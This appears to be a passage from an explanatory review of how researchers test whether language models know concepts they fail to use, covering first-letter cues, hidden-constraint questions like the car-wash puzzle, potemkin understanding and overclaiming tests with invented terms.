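When questioned about a word in a new conversation, a model may answer about whichever word the definition first suggests. One model that could correctly produce "adventure" guessed that its first letter was "E", apparently because the definition had first suggested "escapade". The researchers therefore also asked the question in the conversation where the model had failed, after telling it that its first answer was wrong, much as Brown and McNeill had questioned students who were still searching for a word.

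When asked this way, the models were about as likely to report a tip-of-the-tongue state for words they had failed to recognise as for words they had recognised. The odds ratio was 1.06 (95 per cent interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.50 would mean, for example, that the models reported the state for 60 per cent of the recognised words and 50 per cent of the unrecognised ones, so the study can't exclude a modest ability to tell the two groups apart. The groups also differed less than their labels suggest, since the models produced half of the unrecognised English words when given the first letter.

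How often a model replied "TOT" depended mostly on the model and on whether it was asked in a new conversation or inside the failed one. In a test of 14 models on 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B replied "TOT" four times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words the models recognised but couldn't produce varied far less. Llama 3.1 70B replied "TOT" only 10 times in new conversations, but when asked inside the failed conversation, it did so for 78 per cent of the words it recognised but couldn't produce. When asked at the same point in the "unilateralism" episode, Qwen2.5-72B replied that it didn't know the word.

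Signals computed from the models did better at a different task, separating failed items from successful ones. The score is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Separating failure from success |
|---|---|
| How widely the 20 sampled answers varied | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability the model gave to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
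| Probe on the model's activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Confidence the model stated as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |

None of these signals reliably separated recognised failures from unrecognised ones. They can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong, but not whether a cue is likely to help the model correct it. They are also not good evidence of self-knowledge. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failures better than any of its own signals, with a score of 0.86 to 0.93, so much of what the signals measure may be how hard the word is.

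### Starting the answer to a factual question

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method on factual questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which has the same main title as the reverse-dictionary study by Xu and colleagues. They started the model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. The questions came from three English collections of trivia and search queries. Their main results exclude one-token answers, since the cue would have been the whole answer.

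The tests covered 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Giving the first token as a cue corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of each model's errors. It also spoiled some correct answers, but far fewer than it corrected in every model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, corrected 46 per cent of its errors and lost 5.5 per cent of its correct answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected by the cue stayed between 40 and 50 per cent for all but the weakest models.

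A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points. In a check on two Llama models, a wrong first token that was plausible under the model's own predictions lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A general opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference. Simply starting the response for the model therefore doesn't explain the gain.

The right first token still carries information. Sok and colleagues point out that a model given "P" as the first letter of the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" without knowing the fact. To measure this, they designed a crossed-cue control using questions for which the right start was not among the model's own likely first tokens.

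The control pairs two questions that call for the same type of answer, such as a city. The model gets each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of the other question's answer, so each token is a correct cue once and an incorrect cue once. This cancels out the quirks of particular tokens. For example, a model tends to continue "Leon" as "Leonardo" whatever the question. The main comparison used only questions for which the model had assigned the two first tokens about equal probability before it was given either one.

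Both cues made the models change their answers at similar rates. Llama 3.1 8B changed 74 per cent of its answers after the correct start and 78 per cent after the incorrect one, so a changed answer does not show that the model has recognised anything. However, each of the four models tested continued more confidently after the correct start than after the incorrect one in 60 to 67 per cent of questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

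The preference is real but not strong, since the incorrect start still led to the more confident continuation on at least a third of the questions. Even so, when there were only two starts to choose from, picking the more confident continuation raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these questions from 15 to 25 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the correct cue alone.

Giving the model the start of an answer helped much less when that start could not be taken from the right answer. Sok and colleagues had the same model complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters, then select one using its own probabilities. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64 per cent of the questions, but accuracy rose only from 50 to 52 per cent, because the model usually assigned a higher probability to its original wrong start.

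### Why a letter failed on one set of facts

Xia and colleagues also ran their cue test on facts, where the cue almost never helped. They used 300 English items: 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. Across four models, there were 303 cases in which a model failed to produce the answer but recognised it. The correct cue recovered 6 of these answers, or 2.0 per cent, and a wrong cue recovered 4. The same method had recovered 63 per cent of recognised English words.

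This seems to contradict the results on trivia questions, but the two studies differ in almost every part of the method.

| | Xia and colleagues | Sok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | No right answer in 21 attempts | One wrong answer |
| Size of the cue | One letter or character | One token |
| Where the cue goes | In the question | At the start of the response |
| What counts as a success | At least one right answer in 20 samples | One right answer |
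| Facts | Capitals, products, elements | Trivia and search queries |

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't recall something. Sok and colleagues found that in 43 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the start of the correct name was already among the model's likely first tokens. Giving part of the name corrected 54 per cent of those errors and 40 per cent of the others, so these easier cases only partly explain why the cue helps.

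In the English trivia sets, the cue also helped more when the first token was longer. That token averaged three to four characters, depending on the model family. In Russian, where the first token of an answer is often a single letter, the cue helped less than in English.

A single letter could still help with facts. When Sok and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 8B to first tokens that began with the right character, its accuracy across all English questions rose from 50.0 to 60.5 per cent. On questions where its own answer had begun with the wrong character, accuracy rose from 12 to 36 per cent. The restriction had to match how the model divides words into tokens. Forcing the bare letter as a separate token lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points, and in one case changed the answer from George Carlin to Gore Vidal.

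The choice of facts is the most likely reason for the 2.0 per cent, since one character was enough to help with trivia. Each of the four models failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 items, and such similar counts suggest that they all failed on the same items. Many of these may have been multiplications. Telling a model that the answer to 47 × 83 begins with a 3 does little to help it reach 3,901, because it still has to calculate the remaining digits. Xia and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a model can work out a product from the question but not the form of a word.

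If this is right, the result shows that a first-letter cue doesn't help with arithmetic, but not how well the cue works on stored facts. Running the stricter procedure, with 21 failures and a matched retry, on ordinary trivia questions would answer that question.

### Retrieving a word or searching for one

When a model answers "unilateralism" after being given the letter "u", the letter may have strengthened a link the model had already learned between the meaning and the word, which is retrieval. Or the model may have searched words beginning with "u" for one that fits the meaning, which is constrained search.

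Most of the controls can't distinguish a model that knew the concept from one that searches its vocabulary for a word that fits the letter and the definition. A model that searches would never find an invented word, and it would miss the right word if the letter were wrong. It would also produce the right answer more often than a decoy, because the right answer fits the definition better.

Xia and colleagues compared right answers with decoys that fitted the definition about equally well. In English, giving part of the name elicited 62 per cent of the right answers and 33 per cent of the decoys. This favours retrieval, since a search for any word that fits the definition should have found both about equally often. But the comparison used only 44 definitions, and the interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. The right answers may also be more common words than the decoys, or appear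 more often alongside the words in the definition. In Chinese the difference was only 1 point, which gives no such evidence for retrieval. The first character can also be half of a Chinese word, which would make a search much easier.

A second comparison divided the words into thirds by how many English words share their first letter. If the cue worked only by narrowing a search, it should help most when few words begin with that letter. The cue led to the right word for 65 per cent of the third with the least common first letters and 56 per cent of the third with the most common. This difference fits a search, but it is small and could be chance.

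The trivia results also suggest that the cue works more by helping the model retrieve an answer than by giving the answer away. With step-by-step reasoning, 16 attempts and no cue, Llama 3.1 8B solved 77 per cent of the questions that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all the questions it had originally got wrong. By the standard that Calderon and colleagues used, this suggests that the model had stored many of those answers. Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with the best result from the model's own likely first tokens. When none of those tokens could begin the right answer, the cue's advantage was 8 points if its first token belonged to only one answer in the dataset, but 10 to 16 points if 2 to 20 answers shared it. If the cue worked mainly by giving the answer away, it should have helped most when its first token was unique.

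Even when a model starts an answer correctly, it often gets the rest wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) altered the final activations of eight models just before they answered factual questions, to favour the right first token. The models then began correctly in 83 to 93 per cent of the cases they had previously got wrong, but gave the right full answer in only 31 to 38 per cent. Some of the correct first tokens could also begin a different name. In the remaining cases, the model may never have stored the answer, or may have failed to produce the rest of it after the first token.

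Xia and colleagues conclude that their tests can't distinguish retrieval from search, and that a test that could would need to find signs of the word inside the model before it receives the cue. Cárdenas Piepereit found such signs in three small models. They were weaker but still present when the models failed to name the word, though that study didn't give the models a letter as a cue.

The distinction may not matter much for a question that asks only for a term, because either way the model has the word in its vocabulary and knows its meaning well enough to connect it with the definition. It matters more when the question asks for an explanation, because a capable model can often work one out.

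In the story of the tutored pupils, the question doesn't ask for a word, so a first letter wouldn't help. The evaluator could instead add "Think about how the school chose these 30 pupils." The matched retry repeats the story without that sentence, and a wrong cue might direct attention to the length of the tutoring sessions. If the model explains the result by luck only after the hint about selection, it may have remembered regression to the mean or worked it out from the hint. The evaluator can at least check whether the hint alone produced the answer by adding the same sentence to the twin story, in which the school picks its pupils by lot. If the model still attributes the result to unlucky first scores, it is following the hint rather than the story.

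## Testing whether a known concept is used when nothing names it

In the tests so far, the model had to give a word or an explanation. An evaluator can also test whether the model notices that a concept applies, by asking it to choose between two actions when the right choice depends on something the question doesn't mention.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question of this kind. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most models told them to walk.

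The models very likely knew that a car wash needs a car. Models averaged 40 per cent on a group of questions like this one in *BrainBench* (2026), Yuzhe Tang's set of 100 brainteasers. Tang also thinks the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, examined what the models respond to instead. It compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven open models as the distance to the car wash increased from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to choose one or the other. The preference for walking weakened with distance in both cases, and the two curves had much the same shape.

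Whether the errand required the car made some difference. Qwen3-32B switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee. But driving is the right answer for the car wash at any distance, and only GPT-OSS-120B preferred it at 10 metres. All seven models would have passed if the car wash had been 5 kilometres away, although five of them would also have driven that far for a coffee.

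### Four versions of one question

Three of the same researchers, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), built a fuller test in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They gave 14 models 100 everyday scenarios, each with a goal, a tempting option and a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that rules that option out. For example, the car has to be at the car wash, a sofa is too heavy to carry home on foot, or the nearest shop is closed.

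Each scenario comes in four versions. These examples are invented:

| Version | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | My car is filthy and I want it washed. There's a car wash two minutes away. Walk or drive? | Drive |
| Removed | My sister wants a gift card from the car wash two minutes away. Walk or drive? | Walk |
| Stated | The implicit version, plus: "They can only wash a car that is there." | Drive |
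| Filler | The implicit version, plus: "They repainted the sign last spring." | Drive |

The test includes the removed version because a model can answer the implicit one correctly without using the constraint. A model that always picks the more cautious option, such as taking the car or phoning ahead, will pass every implicit question but fail removed versions, for example by choosing to drive two minutes to collect a gift card.

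To measure this, Li and colleagues define a bias index:

bias index = accuracy on the implicit version − accuracy on the removed version

A model that always chooses the cautious option scores 1 − 0 = +1, and one that always takes the tempting option scores −1. A perfect model scores zero, but so does one that tosses a coin, since it gets half of each version right. The index therefore needs the two accuracies beside it. Li and colleagues also multiply the two accuracies for each scenario and average the results, which estimates how often a model would get both versions right in separate conversations. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent except for the index:

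| Model | Implicit | Removed | Bias index | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2 | 50.5 | +0.29 | 34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6 | 60.4 | +0.28 | 52.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8 | 71.5 | +0.21 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.2 | 88.3 | 83.5 | +0.05 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 76.5 | 0.00 | 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6 | 87.2 | −0.19 | 59.5 |

Li and colleagues describe two types of failure. Seven of the 14 models had an index above +0.10, meaning they tended to apply constraints that weren't there. Two, both from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family, had an index below −0.10, meaning they tended to miss real ones. The other five fell in between. Kimi K2.5 came first on the implicit questions alone, but Grok 4.2 was the best at getting both versions right. Qwen3-14B looks perfectly balanced on the index, although it got about a quarter of each version wrong.

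### Whether only the constraint was removed

The gift-card question removes the constraint but also changes the errand. Extra changes like this were common in the Heuristic Override Benchmark, the earlier collection from which Li and colleagues took their scenarios. Its versions without the constraint differed in length from the originals by an average of ten words, so a model might change its answer because of something other than the constraint.

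*The Model Says Walk* therefore introduced a stricter set of 100 pairs. The two versions of a pair differ in length by at most two words, and 22 paid annotators rated the scenarios to confirm that the change reverses the action people prefer. Many candidates failed, and the researchers dropped 15 that still fell short after a rewrite, including the benchmark's own car-wash scenario.

Ten models were tested this way in July 2026. They still over-applied constraints, choosing the cautious action in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases where the constraint had been removed. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the cautious answer to both versions in 19 scenarios and the tempting answer to both in none. GPT-OSS-120B gave the cautious answer to both in 19 and the tempting answer to both in 14. It had seemed only to miss constraints because it was measured by a difference between two averages, in which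 opposite errors cancel out.

The hardest constraints were still those that required something to be present. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models' answer was "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

### Stating the constraint and climbing a hint ladder

A model that fails the implicit version but passes the stated one can act on the constraint once someone mentions it. But an extra sentence might change the answer just by making the model answer more carefully. The filler version controls for this, as the matched retry does for a cue.

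In Li and colleagues' results, models were between 2 and 29 percentage points more accurate when the question stated the constraint than when it had filler added instead. Gemini 3 Pro gained the least and Llama 4 Scout the most. Part of this gain arises because the filler lowered accuracy for all 14 models. With the constraint left implicit, Llama 4 Scout got 79.2 per cent of the unchanged questions right, compared with 63.2 per cent with filler and 92.6 per cent with the constraint stated, so 16 of its 29 points came from the filler. Compared with the unchanged questions, stating the constraint raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 18 points.

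Filler is the fairer baseline if any added sentence distracts a model equally, but an irrelevant remark about a repainted sign probably distracts more than a relevant one. *The Model Says Walk* matched its filler to the stated constraint in length, grammar and position, and this filler changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. With this filler as the baseline, the gain from stating the constraint was 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 or less for the other models.

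An evaluator can also reveal the constraint gradually with a hint ladder. Each rung adds a clearer hint, and the evaluator records the lowest rung at which the model improves. Li and colleagues' ladder has five rungs, from no hint to something close to the full constraint. Each hint has three matched controls, which add similar text without the useful information.

Six models completed the ladder. Their accuracy rose at every rung, while the controls stayed within 4 points of the starting level. The researchers had decided in advance to look for the first rung where a hint beat its best control by at least 10 points. Models that tended to over-apply constraints reached that margin at the second hint. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.4, which were more balanced, reached it at the third.

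The last rung has to leave the question unchanged. One "explicit" variant in the older benchmark stated that the car was at home and changed the question to "How do I get the car to the car wash?" A model can hardly answer "walk" to that question, but it no longer has to choose between walking and driving.

The same design works for regression to the mean. Suppose the story reads: "In September, the 30 pupils with the lowest reading scores started after-school tutoring. Nobody else had a tutor. By December they had gained six points on the rest of the school. The head teacher wants to report six points as the effect of the tutoring. Is that about right, or probably too high?"

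| Version | Change to the story | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | None | Too high |
| Removed | The school picks 30 pupils by lot | About right |
| Stated | Adds: "Pupils picked for low scores usually come closer to the average on their next test." | Too high |
| Filler | Adds: "Pupils took both tests in the main hall before their morning break." | Too high |

A model that treats every claim about teaching as exaggerated will answer "too high" each time and get three of the four versions right, failing only the removed version. In a ladder of hints, the first could be that the school used the September scores to choose the pupils, and the next that some of them had slept badly before that test.

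### Instructions to think harder

One possible remedy is to tell the model to look for what the question leaves out. Li and colleagues tried four instructions on ten models, asking them to reason step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, break the goal into steps, or imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable.

On average, the instructions raised accuracy on implicit questions by only 1 to 4 points and lowered it on removed questions by 42 to 48 points. Models mentioned the constraint in 84 to 96 per cent of their answers, up from 30 to 50 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the instructions made the models mention the constraint whether or not it applied. Their count of mentions is crude, because it includes any answer that shares two content words with the written constraint. "You don't need the car for a gift card from the car wash" could count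 as a mention even though it correctly sets the constraint aside.

They reported the same pattern for written reasoning. Four models got 60 to 79 per cent of the removed questions right in the original test, but no more than 22 per cent in the test with reasoning budgets of 256 to 16,384 tokens, and the size of the budget made little difference.

Two results give good reason to doubt that the harm was this large. DeepSeek-R1 always writes out its reasoning and has no setting for how much, so the budget test gave it essentially the same task as before. But its accuracy on removed questions fell from 76 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent, so something other than the amount of reasoning must have changed. The published table also gives Claude Opus 4.6 an accuracy of −2 per cent at one setting, which is impossible.

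The grading may be the cause. Li and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-32B, judge every answer, using a prompt from the earlier benchmark, which showed its judge the constraint. *The Model Says Walk* reports a test of this effect in which GPT-5.4 graded 480 answers under two rubrics. When the rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes. When the rubric also described the constraint from the implicit version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed questions as wrong.

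The studies found very different effects even when the same model was given the same instruction. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions lowered its accuracy on removed questions by 45 points in Li and colleagues' study. On the human-checked pairs, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 5 points. On the older benchmark, it raised the share of removed questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts by 12 points.

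The human-checked pairs are the best evidence of the three, because they are more closely matched and a program read the model's choice from a fixed format. On those pairs, the first three instructions did little for any of the four models tested, but the instruction to imagine something missing made DeepSeek-R1 choose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often in the removed cases.

An instruction can also raise a model's overall score while lowering its score on the implicit questions, which the instruction was supposed to improve. On the older benchmark, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions raised its overall score from 51 to 58 per cent but lowered its score on the implicit questions from 67 to 57 per cent. The whole gain came from the removed questions, so an evaluator has to report scores on the implicit and removed questions separately.

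### Signs of the constraint inside two models

Li and colleagues also looked for the constraint in the activations of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, to tell implicit questions from removed ones. It was right 94.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. In both models, however, the strength of this signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model preferred the right answer (rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22).

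Copying activations from the last token of the stated version into the implicit version raised the typical odds of the right answer over the tempting one from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1 in Qwen3-14B. The same operation on removed questions only lowered the odds, from about 5:1 to 2:1, so the copied activations did not simply transfer the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS-20B, copying changed almost nothing.

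Li and colleagues conclude that both models know the constraint but that this information often doesn't affect their decisions. The copying experiment supports this for Qwen3-14B. The probe is weaker evidence, because it only had to distinguish two sets of questions. If one version is about washing a car and the other about a gift card, a probe can separate them by detecting which errand is mentioned. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was 87.5 per cent accurate at the fourth of 24 layers, which is consistent with it detecting a difference in wording but doesn't prove that it did.

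### Defining a concept and then misusing it

A model can also fail to use a concept that the question does name. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. In one example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled in a missing word in such a poem with one that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't.

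Their argument starts from exams, where we accept a few good answers as proof that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and also write faulty haikus.

Mancoridis and colleagues define this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that gives 1 to every text it counts as a valid definition or example and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of texts such that any interpretation a human might hold that agrees with f* on the whole set must be f* itself. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone but differs from f* on some other text. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. An exam built on keystones is a valid test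 of models if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

To look for such cases, they used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had three tasks for each concept it had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
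|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Do these two words form a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | About 27 per cent |
| Generate | Write a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Edit | Complete this haiku | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The first rate, for classification, is the highest only because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing would score 1. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. Before the doubling, classification had the fewest wrong answers of any task. Still, a model that defines a concept correctly but misjudges more than a quarter of examples doesn't have a reliable grasp of it.

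The claim that people don't fail in this way is much less secure. People can recite a law without fully understanding it, as the physics students Hestenes described did, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to a group of people. They give examples of mistakes they think someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but the examples don't show how many of the 40 per cent were of that kind.

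They considered whether a definition is enough to show that a model knows a concept. In a simulation, they also required correct answers to several classification questions before crediting a model with the concept, then tested it on ten more. The stricter requirement helped only modestly.

Some of the answer keys also depend on judgement. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. It is less clear whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy, for instance, than whether two words rhyme.

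A second experiment avoids this problem by having each model check its own work. The model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then classified it in a new conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 2 per cent or less. The published figures are again double these rates. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong.

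All three tasks in the main experiment name the concept, so they can't show whether a model would use it without being prompted. A version without the name could give the model the same Reddit post and ask what is wrong with the writer's reasoning. If the model fails that question but classifies the post correctly when asked about sunk costs, it can apply the concept but didn't use it when nothing named it. If it fails both, it may not be able to apply the concept at all.

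### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

When a model gets a specialist task wrong, the evaluator can let it request information that would help. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They showed models pairs of similar patents and asked whether both described the same invention. The right answer was always no, but Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for about 70 per cent of the pairs.

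The researchers then had the model write six questions about each patent, three about basic terms and three about deeper matters such as the purpose of the invention. They asked it to judge the pair again with one of three kinds of help:

- the questions alone
- the questions with the model's own answers
- the questions with answers based on passages from scientific papers.

If the model lacked the necessary knowledge, only the papers should have helped much. The questions alone helped a little, but the model's own answers helped considerably. The papers helped most, but they improved on the model's own answers by less than those answers had improved on the original prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model made most of the errors because it didn't use knowledge it had.

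This method has an advantage over a hint ladder because the evaluator supplies no hints. The model itself writes the questions that act as cues. The best questions didn't always come from the most capable model. Llama 3B did best with the smaller 1B model's questions, which tended to be about what things are.

But the test has no equivalent of the removed version. Every pair describes two different inventions, so anything that makes the model say "no" more often looks like better understanding. A list of questions and answers about each patent might do that by drawing attention to details. This is a real risk, because Wu and colleagues found that Mistral 7B tended to say "yes" whether they asked if two patents were the same or different. Running all three conditions on pairs of texts that describe the same invention as well would show whether the extra material helps the model tell matching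 pairs from non-matching ones.

### Noticing that two passages are alike

A model can also use a concept without its name by recognising that a new case resembles a familiar one. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of analogy. In the first, models compared short stories that people had written to illustrate proverbs. Two stories matched if they illustrated the same proverb, even if one was about a business and the other about a village. In the second, models looked for phrases with parallel structure in Latin sermons by Augustine.

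In both tasks, the model had to rank matching passages above the others. The score, mean average precision, is 1 when every match comes first. McGovern and colleagues asked models for rankings and compared these with rankings from probes on the activations of Llama models.

| | Probe on Llama 1B | Llama 1B when asked | GPT-5.2 when asked | Claude Opus 4.5 when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
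| Sermons | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as a sign that the small model encodes the parallels in the sermons but can't use them when asked. But ranking the candidates only by their distance from the first phrase scored 0.98, better than the probe, because parallel phrases usually stand close together. The probe may therefore have detected little more than position. When the researchers asked the models directly, they shuffled the candidates to hide that clue, so the probe and the prompt didn't test the same ability.

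The probe and the prompt both scored 0.35 on the stories, but this agreement is also weak support for either if the model was guessing. When asked, Llama 1B ranked a matching story above a non-matching one 49 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would give. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025), a study of how models process analogies internally, makes a more cautious form of the claim, reporting that applying a relation to a new case is often as much of an obstacle as encoding it.

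The larger models did far better. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 put the matching story first in 89 per cent of such comparisons, even though some of the non-matching stories had similar characters and settings. The prompt didn't include the proverb, but it did include an instruction to look for a parallel, which people asking for advice about a failing business don't usually give.

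## Separating knowledge from answer style

Two models that know the same things about a concept can score very differently on the tests described so far because they answer in different ways. A terse model may credit the tutors in one sentence and leave out luck, even though it could have explained the role of luck. A model that lists 15 possible causes will probably include luck, whether or not it can say why luck matters in this story. An agreeable model may never mention luck, but say "yes" when the evaluator asks if regression to the mean could be the explanation, as it would for almost any other concept. An evaluator who counts only correct answers will conclude that the other two models know the concept and the terse one doesn't.

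Answer style means habits of answering that don't depend on knowing the item. To detect such a habit, an evaluator needs some questions where the habit leads to a wrong answer.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Psychologists ran into this problem with people who exaggerate what they know. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, describe a questionnaire in which people rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 (most familiar). Thirty of the items are foils, which are plausible but made up. The sample page in Paulhus and Harms (2004), *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, mixes "asteroid" and "plate tectonics" with "cholarine", "ultralipid" and "plates of parallax".

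Some earlier researchers counted only the foils (made-up items) that people claimed to know. Paulhus and colleagues objected that this wastes information, because people who overclaim also exaggerate their familiarity with real items. They scored the answers with signal detection theory, which gives one number for how well a person tells real items from foils and another for how readily the person says "yes".

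The two numbers seem to measure different things. Paulhus and Harms found that, among Canadian students, the first number correlated 0.46 with an IQ test and 0.01 with a measure of narcissism. The second correlated 0.04 with the IQ test and 0.24 with narcissism.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory assumes that every term produces some familiarity, and that a person or model answers "yes" when that familiarity exceeds a threshold. Real terms are more familiar on average than made-up ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

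Both are calculated from the hit rate H (the share of real terms claimed) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of foils claimed). z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means a readiness to say "yes", and a positive c means a reluctance. This illustrative example compares two invented models:

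| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms claimed | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Invented terms claimed | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 | 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 |
| c | −0.77 | +0.16 |

A claims to know 20 more of the real terms than B does, but it also claims more of the invented ones and is worse at telling the two apart. If A's threshold for claiming a term were raised until it claimed only 20 of the invented terms, the theory predicts that it would claim about 57 of the real ones, compared with B's 70.

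With 100 terms of each kind, the difference in d′ could be chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. At the same rates, the interval would exclude zero with roughly 280 terms of each kind. The difference in c is much clearer, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.2. A test can therefore need far fewer terms to show that two models differ in answer style than to show that they differ in knowledge.

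The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of terms before dividing. Paulhus and Harms also tried subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 30 points for A and 50 for B. This difference predicted IQ scores about as well as d′.

### Making foils for a language model

A published questionnaire is a poor source of foils (invented terms). *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT scored perfectly on the overclaiming questionnaire twice, and that the researchers then stopped using it. The model may have been good at spotting foils, or its training text may have included the questionnaire with the foils marked.

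Terms from novels and films have a similar weakness. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that statements about fictional things were more familiar to models than statements with newly made-up content, judging by the probabilities the models gave to each.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 new terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they spliced "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and put it in place of "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search on a subset still flagged 4.6 per cent as existing, but removing those didn't change the findings.

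Dropping every foil that a tested model claims to know would remove the errors that a test of overclaiming is meant to catch. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, discarded 697 of 1,158 candidates this way, but they had a good reason, because they needed items that none of their models would recognise.

### Explaining a term that does not exist

Jung and Gonen asked 23 models several kinds of question about their invented terms. Some questions asked whether the term existed, while others, such as "What does 'X' mean?", presupposed that it did. The table shows how often six of the models treated the term as real instead of declining to answer or expressing doubt.

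| Model | Asked whether the term exists (%) | Asked what it means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 |

GPT-OSS 20B almost always doubted the invented terms when asked about them directly, but explained more than half of them when the question assumed they were real. Some of these explanations are more reasonable than they sound, because a reader could work out a sensible meaning from the words in the term. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is invented, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin.

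Jung and Gonen found that models that declined to explain invented terms more often also tended to decline more often on real ones. The correlation was 0.78 for rare real terms but only 0.31 for common ones. Without real terms in the test, an evaluator would therefore mistake general caution for good judgement. The real terms should be obscure, since even a weak model can tell a common word like "asteroid" from an invented one like "cholarine".

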